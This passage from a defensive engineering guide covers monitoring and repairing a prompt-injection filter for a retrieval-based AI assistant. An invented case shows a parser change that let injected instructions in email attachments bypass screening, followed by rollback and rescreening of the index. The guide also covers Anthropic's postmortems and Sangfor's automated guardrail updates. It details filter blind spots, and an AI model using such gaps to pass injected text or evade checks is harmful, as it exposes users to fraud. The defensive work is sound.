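Lowering the threshold takes one line of configuration, but it would not help if the filter never processes the attacks it misses, and nobody knows yet whether it does. Disabling tools would not stop a fake notice of a changed bank account from leading to a payment, since an employee who believes the assistant's answer can pay without using the assistant. On Tuesday morning, the operator therefore excludes email from retrieval. The assistant has to tell users about this, or it might answer the question about pump seals from an outdated internal page without warning them.

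The operator should log the start and end of each restriction, as it would a release. Without that record, someone reviewing the metrics a year later may not know why email blocks dropped to zero on a particular Tuesday.

An engineer on call should be able to tighten a control without asking anyone. Loosening one needs more care because complaints create one-sided pressure to loosen. In the Coalition's sample table of responsibilities, an engineer takes a model offline, an incident commander is accountable and legal staff are consulted. The table doesn't cover changing a filter's threshold, so operators need to add that. Any looser threshold, new exemption or lifted restriction should require approval from the policy owner, who should first see its catch rate and false-positive rate on labelled items. The support team can request the change and an engineer can propose it, but neither should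 approve it. If an emergency forces a quick decision, the looser setting should expire after a day or two unless the policy owner renews it.

### The order of investigation

The investigation should begin with the measurement, then move to screening coverage, the affected source class, version stamps, replay and, finally, new threats. The early checks take little effort and rule out faults that would make the later checks misleading.

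Monitoring software can fail as silently as a guardrail. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes 67 checks that had tested nothing for months because they were running empty commands, and a monitoring script that was down for seven days. The remedy in that system was to break something on purpose and see whether each check detected it. In the invented case, the operator first confirms that the test set and log fields have not changed since last week, then runs 300 fresh attacks, of which the filter catches 151. Reviewers also label 200 of Monday's 578 blocked passages and find 35 harmful ones, compared with 62 at launch, so more of the blocks are mistakes even though their number is the same.

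Next, the operator checks screening coverage. The filter received all 40,000 email passages and returned a verdict on each, and the application acted on every flag. This rules out timeouts and the fault Liao found in NeMo Guardrails, where a detection never led to a block. If the operator also counted characters, they would see that the filter no longer reads all the retrieved text, and could go almost straight to checking the parser.

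The seeded tests for internal and web pages give their usual results, so the fault is confined to email. Of the 100 test emails, the filter catches 50 of the 55 with the attack in the body and none of the 45 with the attack in an attachment.

Real faults can be just as narrow. The Copilot error from the opening section affected only the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The writer at Office 365 for IT Pros tested the control by sending a message labelled confidential about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about it. Copilot refused to disclose the contents, but the fix had already arrived. If Microsoft had run such a test in every folder, it would probably have found the error before customers did. Microsoft's advisory is dated 13 days after customers first reported the error.

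Version stamps then show which components changed between the last good result and the first bad one. Saturday's release changed the email parser and the filter's software library. Both have the right date, so the stamps cannot settle which is responsible. The operator replays the same 100 test emails through all four combinations in a separate copy of the system:

| Email parser | Filter library | Attacks caught |
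|---|---|---:|
| Old | Old | 90 |
| Old | New | 90 |
| New | Old | 50 |
| New | New | 50 |

The parser is the cause. To find out how, the operator replays all of Monday's emails through both versions of the parser and compares the filter's verdicts. With the new parser, the filter misses 80 harmful passages that it blocks with the old one. The new parser stores attachment text in a separate field, which the application adds to the prompt but does not send to the filter. The filter also blocks 80 harmless passages that it passes with the old parser. These passages contain the company's own banner warning staff not to follow instructions from outside senders, which the old parser removed. The two changes cancel out, so the daily count stays at 578.

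If the old release had also caught only 50, the operator would have to check whether the test emails had become harder. The operator checks for new threats last because seeded attacks from a fixed pool cannot reveal them, and recognizing them requires people who can read and label recent attacks. The early restrictions protect users if a new threat turns out to be the cause.

### Rollback and renewed screening

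The operator reinstalls the old parser on Wednesday evening, so the filter can read the attachments of emails that arrive from then on. But the index still contains 99,000 emails that went through the new parser: 90,000 from the past 30 days and about 9,000 that arrived after the release. Their attachments are in the field that the filter does not read. If the operator lifted the restriction now, the assistant would retrieve them on Thursday with the same result as on Monday.

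A seeded test could easily hide this. New test emails go through the old parser, so the filter catches 90 of them right after the rollback, regardless of what else is in the index. Monday's test emails are more useful because they went through the faulty parser. The operator should consider the repair complete only when the filter catches about 90 of those too.

Because each passage carries its parser version, the operator can find all 99,000 emails with one query. About 75,000 have no attachment and can return to search at once. The other 24,000 stay hidden while the operator reparses the original files, runs the filter on the full text, and replaces the stored passages and their embeddings. The Coalition's sample procedure for a poisoned index has similar steps: removing the suspect item from the index, having a person review it, and then regenerating the embeddings. If 150 of the 24,000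 emails are harmful and the filter catches 90 per cent, it will find 135. The other 15 would probably have got through even without the new parser.

*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) points out that defences that block harmful text at answer time often don't identify what to remove from the stored documents after an incident. Email services already do some of this cleanup. Microsoft's *Zero-hour auto purge* describes a feature that finds and neutralizes malicious messages after they reach a mailbox. But an assistant's index may still have its own copy of such a message, so the connector has to pass the removal on to the index.

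The operator also has to deal with the harmful passages that have already reached the model. On Monday, about 100 got past the filter, compared with 20 on a normal day. Once the second screening has identified the documents, the operator can use the request identifiers to find the answers and tool calls that followed. If an employee saved one of those answers to a shared drive, the assistant may since have indexed it as an internal page.

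Rolling back the parser removes the trigger but leaves the underlying weakness. *When Errors Become Narratives* separates a root cause into what set off the failure, what spread it, and what hid it. Here, the new parser set off the failure, the application spread it because it can add text to the prompt without sending that text to the filter, and a steady block count hid it. The lasting repair is to make the application send the filter every field that goes into the prompt. The operator can then reinstall the new parser and repeat the tests on the live system. In the study's production system, failures recurred within days when the lesson drawn from them ended with a single fix, and one repair tested only in development failed twice in a day after release.

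### Other combinations of metrics

The email case combined steady blocks with failing seeded tests. Other combinations suggest different causes, and most of them have at least one harmless explanation:

| What changed | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer blocks, steady seeded tests | Fewer attacks; fewer untrusted passages; real traffic bypasses the filter | Calculate expected blocks by source class, then send seeded items by the route that ordinary requests take |
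| Steady blocks, failing seeded tests | More misses offset by more false positives; a fault in the tests | Replay the same items on the previous release, and label a sample of blocks |
| Fewer blocks, failing seeded tests | A higher threshold; timeouts; flags that no longer lead to blocks | Compare the numbers that arrived, were examined, were flagged and were acted on |
| More blocks, steady seeded tests | An attack; more false positives; a ranker that favours untrusted text | Label a sample of blocks, and compare source shares before and after ranking |
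| Higher citation coverage, lower support | A prompt that demands citations; a new judge | Rescore saved answers with the old judge, then rerun the questions with the old prompt |
| Fewer policy rejections, more structural ones | A model that proposes fewer forbidden calls; forbidden calls in a broken format; a policy check that misses more | Run the policy check on readable malformed payloads, and send a seeded forbidden one |
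| Fewer false positives, no new release | A higher threshold; an exempted sender; less difficult traffic | Run labelled harmful and harmless items at the current settings |
| Steady results on old attacks, more misses on recent ones | A new threat; harder test items | Have people compare the two sets, and run both through the launch version |

If the filter blocks less while results on the seeded tests hold steady, that is usually a good sign, but only if the tests take the same path as real traffic. If a new mailbox bypasses the filter, the seeded tests will still pass and the filter will have less to block. For the citation row, the first step should be to rescore this month's answers with the old judge, because this needs no new answers. If their support scores match last month's, the judge has changed and the assistant probably has not.

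### A fault that existing evaluations missed

Replay works only if the tests can reproduce the fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three errors that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025 and that the company's evaluations failed to reveal. The errors affected the quality of answers, not a guardrail, but the reasons for the delay in finding them also apply to guardrail faults.

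On 5 August, Anthropic's systems began misrouting 0.8 per cent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Two more errors followed on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across servers made the routing error worse, and it peaked at 16 per cent of requests two days later. Engineers deployed the routing fix on 4 September and rolled back the changes behind the other two errors between 2 and 12 September.

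Anthropic already used benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and small trial groups, and it gives several reasons why these did not find the cause. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test of the final result could still pass. The evaluations were noisy, and the three errors produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made user reports contradictory. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the relevant conversations. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

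A small routing fault would be equally hard to see in the invented email tests. If 0.8 per cent of emails went to a server where the filter did not work, misses would rise from 10 to 10.7 in 100. Recording the server in each test result would make the fault much clearer. Five or six of the week's 700 tests would reach that server, and all would miss. At the normal miss rate, five misses in five tests would happen by chance only about once in 100,000 times. With a hosted guardrail, however, the customer often cannot tell which server responded. Each test should also start a new session, because Anthropic's routing tended to keep follow-up requests on the same server, so a long session might never reach the faulty one.

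One of the errors also shows why the operator should replay combinations of components. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a fault in how its software chose the next token. The following August, engineers fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper compiler error. That error depended on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, so a single replay with the old component would not have been reliable evidence.

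Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Similar problems still occurred in 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a new instruction to keep answers short passed several weeks of internal tests. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations to measure the effect of each line. One showed a 3 per cent drop, and they withdrew the instruction four days after its release. Another error affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Operators should therefore replay saved cases on the exact version that users have, including its temporary settings.

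### Updating a guardrail for new threats

If replay shows that the control works as it did at launch but recent attacks still get through, rolling back will not help, and the guardrail needs an update. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor has automated most of the updating process for a guardrail that checks users' requests and models' answers.

The system looks for two kinds of failure. For familiar harm in a new disguise, such as a dangerous request rewritten in classical Chinese, it relies on people. Sangfor's security team collects examples from customers, its own attack exercises, research papers and forums. Harmful subjects that the guardrail never learned, such as help with gambling, come to light mainly when customers report them. Software also searches the traffic for unfamiliar subjects by calculating a novelty score for each conversation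 $x$:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{x'} \bigl(1 - \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x'))\bigr)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the conversation's embedding, and the sum covers the ten training examples closest to $x$. The system keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training data's scores and groups the similar ones together. Once a group has at least 30 members, the security team decides whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic, or noise.

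After people confirm a threat, language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples. The system checks them and builds the training set mainly from cases that the current guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about. It then trains a new version from the base model, using the examples kept from every round. A version is ready for release if its F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. After two failed attempts, the system passes the threat to a person. Since each version starts from the base model, Sangfor can replace a bad version with the previous one.

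One round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about 2 hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. The team had previously handled three or four threats a month. Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats without further help once people had confirmed them. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models could not write good examples.

The updates can correct both missed detections and false alarms. On requests for help with gambling, the catch rate rose from 43 to 99 per cent. On attacks framed as role-play, the original guardrail caught 97 per cent but wrongly flagged 67 per cent of the harmless examples, which the update reduced to under 2 per cent. Over six rounds, scores rose on five of six public benchmarks and fell by 0.2 points on the other, so the updates do not seem to have weakened the guardrail elsewhere.

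The 16 to 24 hours do not include the time a threat spends undetected, which could be much longer. A fraud aimed at one purchasing department might consist of five emails a month and never form a group of 30. The novelty score can also miss an attack whose meaning is close to something in the training data. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it could overlook an attack spread over several messages. The test sets come from threats that Sangfor had already found, so the 14 successes do not show how many other threats went unnoticed.

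An operator who adopted this approach for retrieved documents would also need to consider where the guardrail runs. A guardrail that checks passages at retrieval automatically applies its latest version to old documents, but if it scans documents only when they enter the index, the operator has to rescan the whole index after every update.
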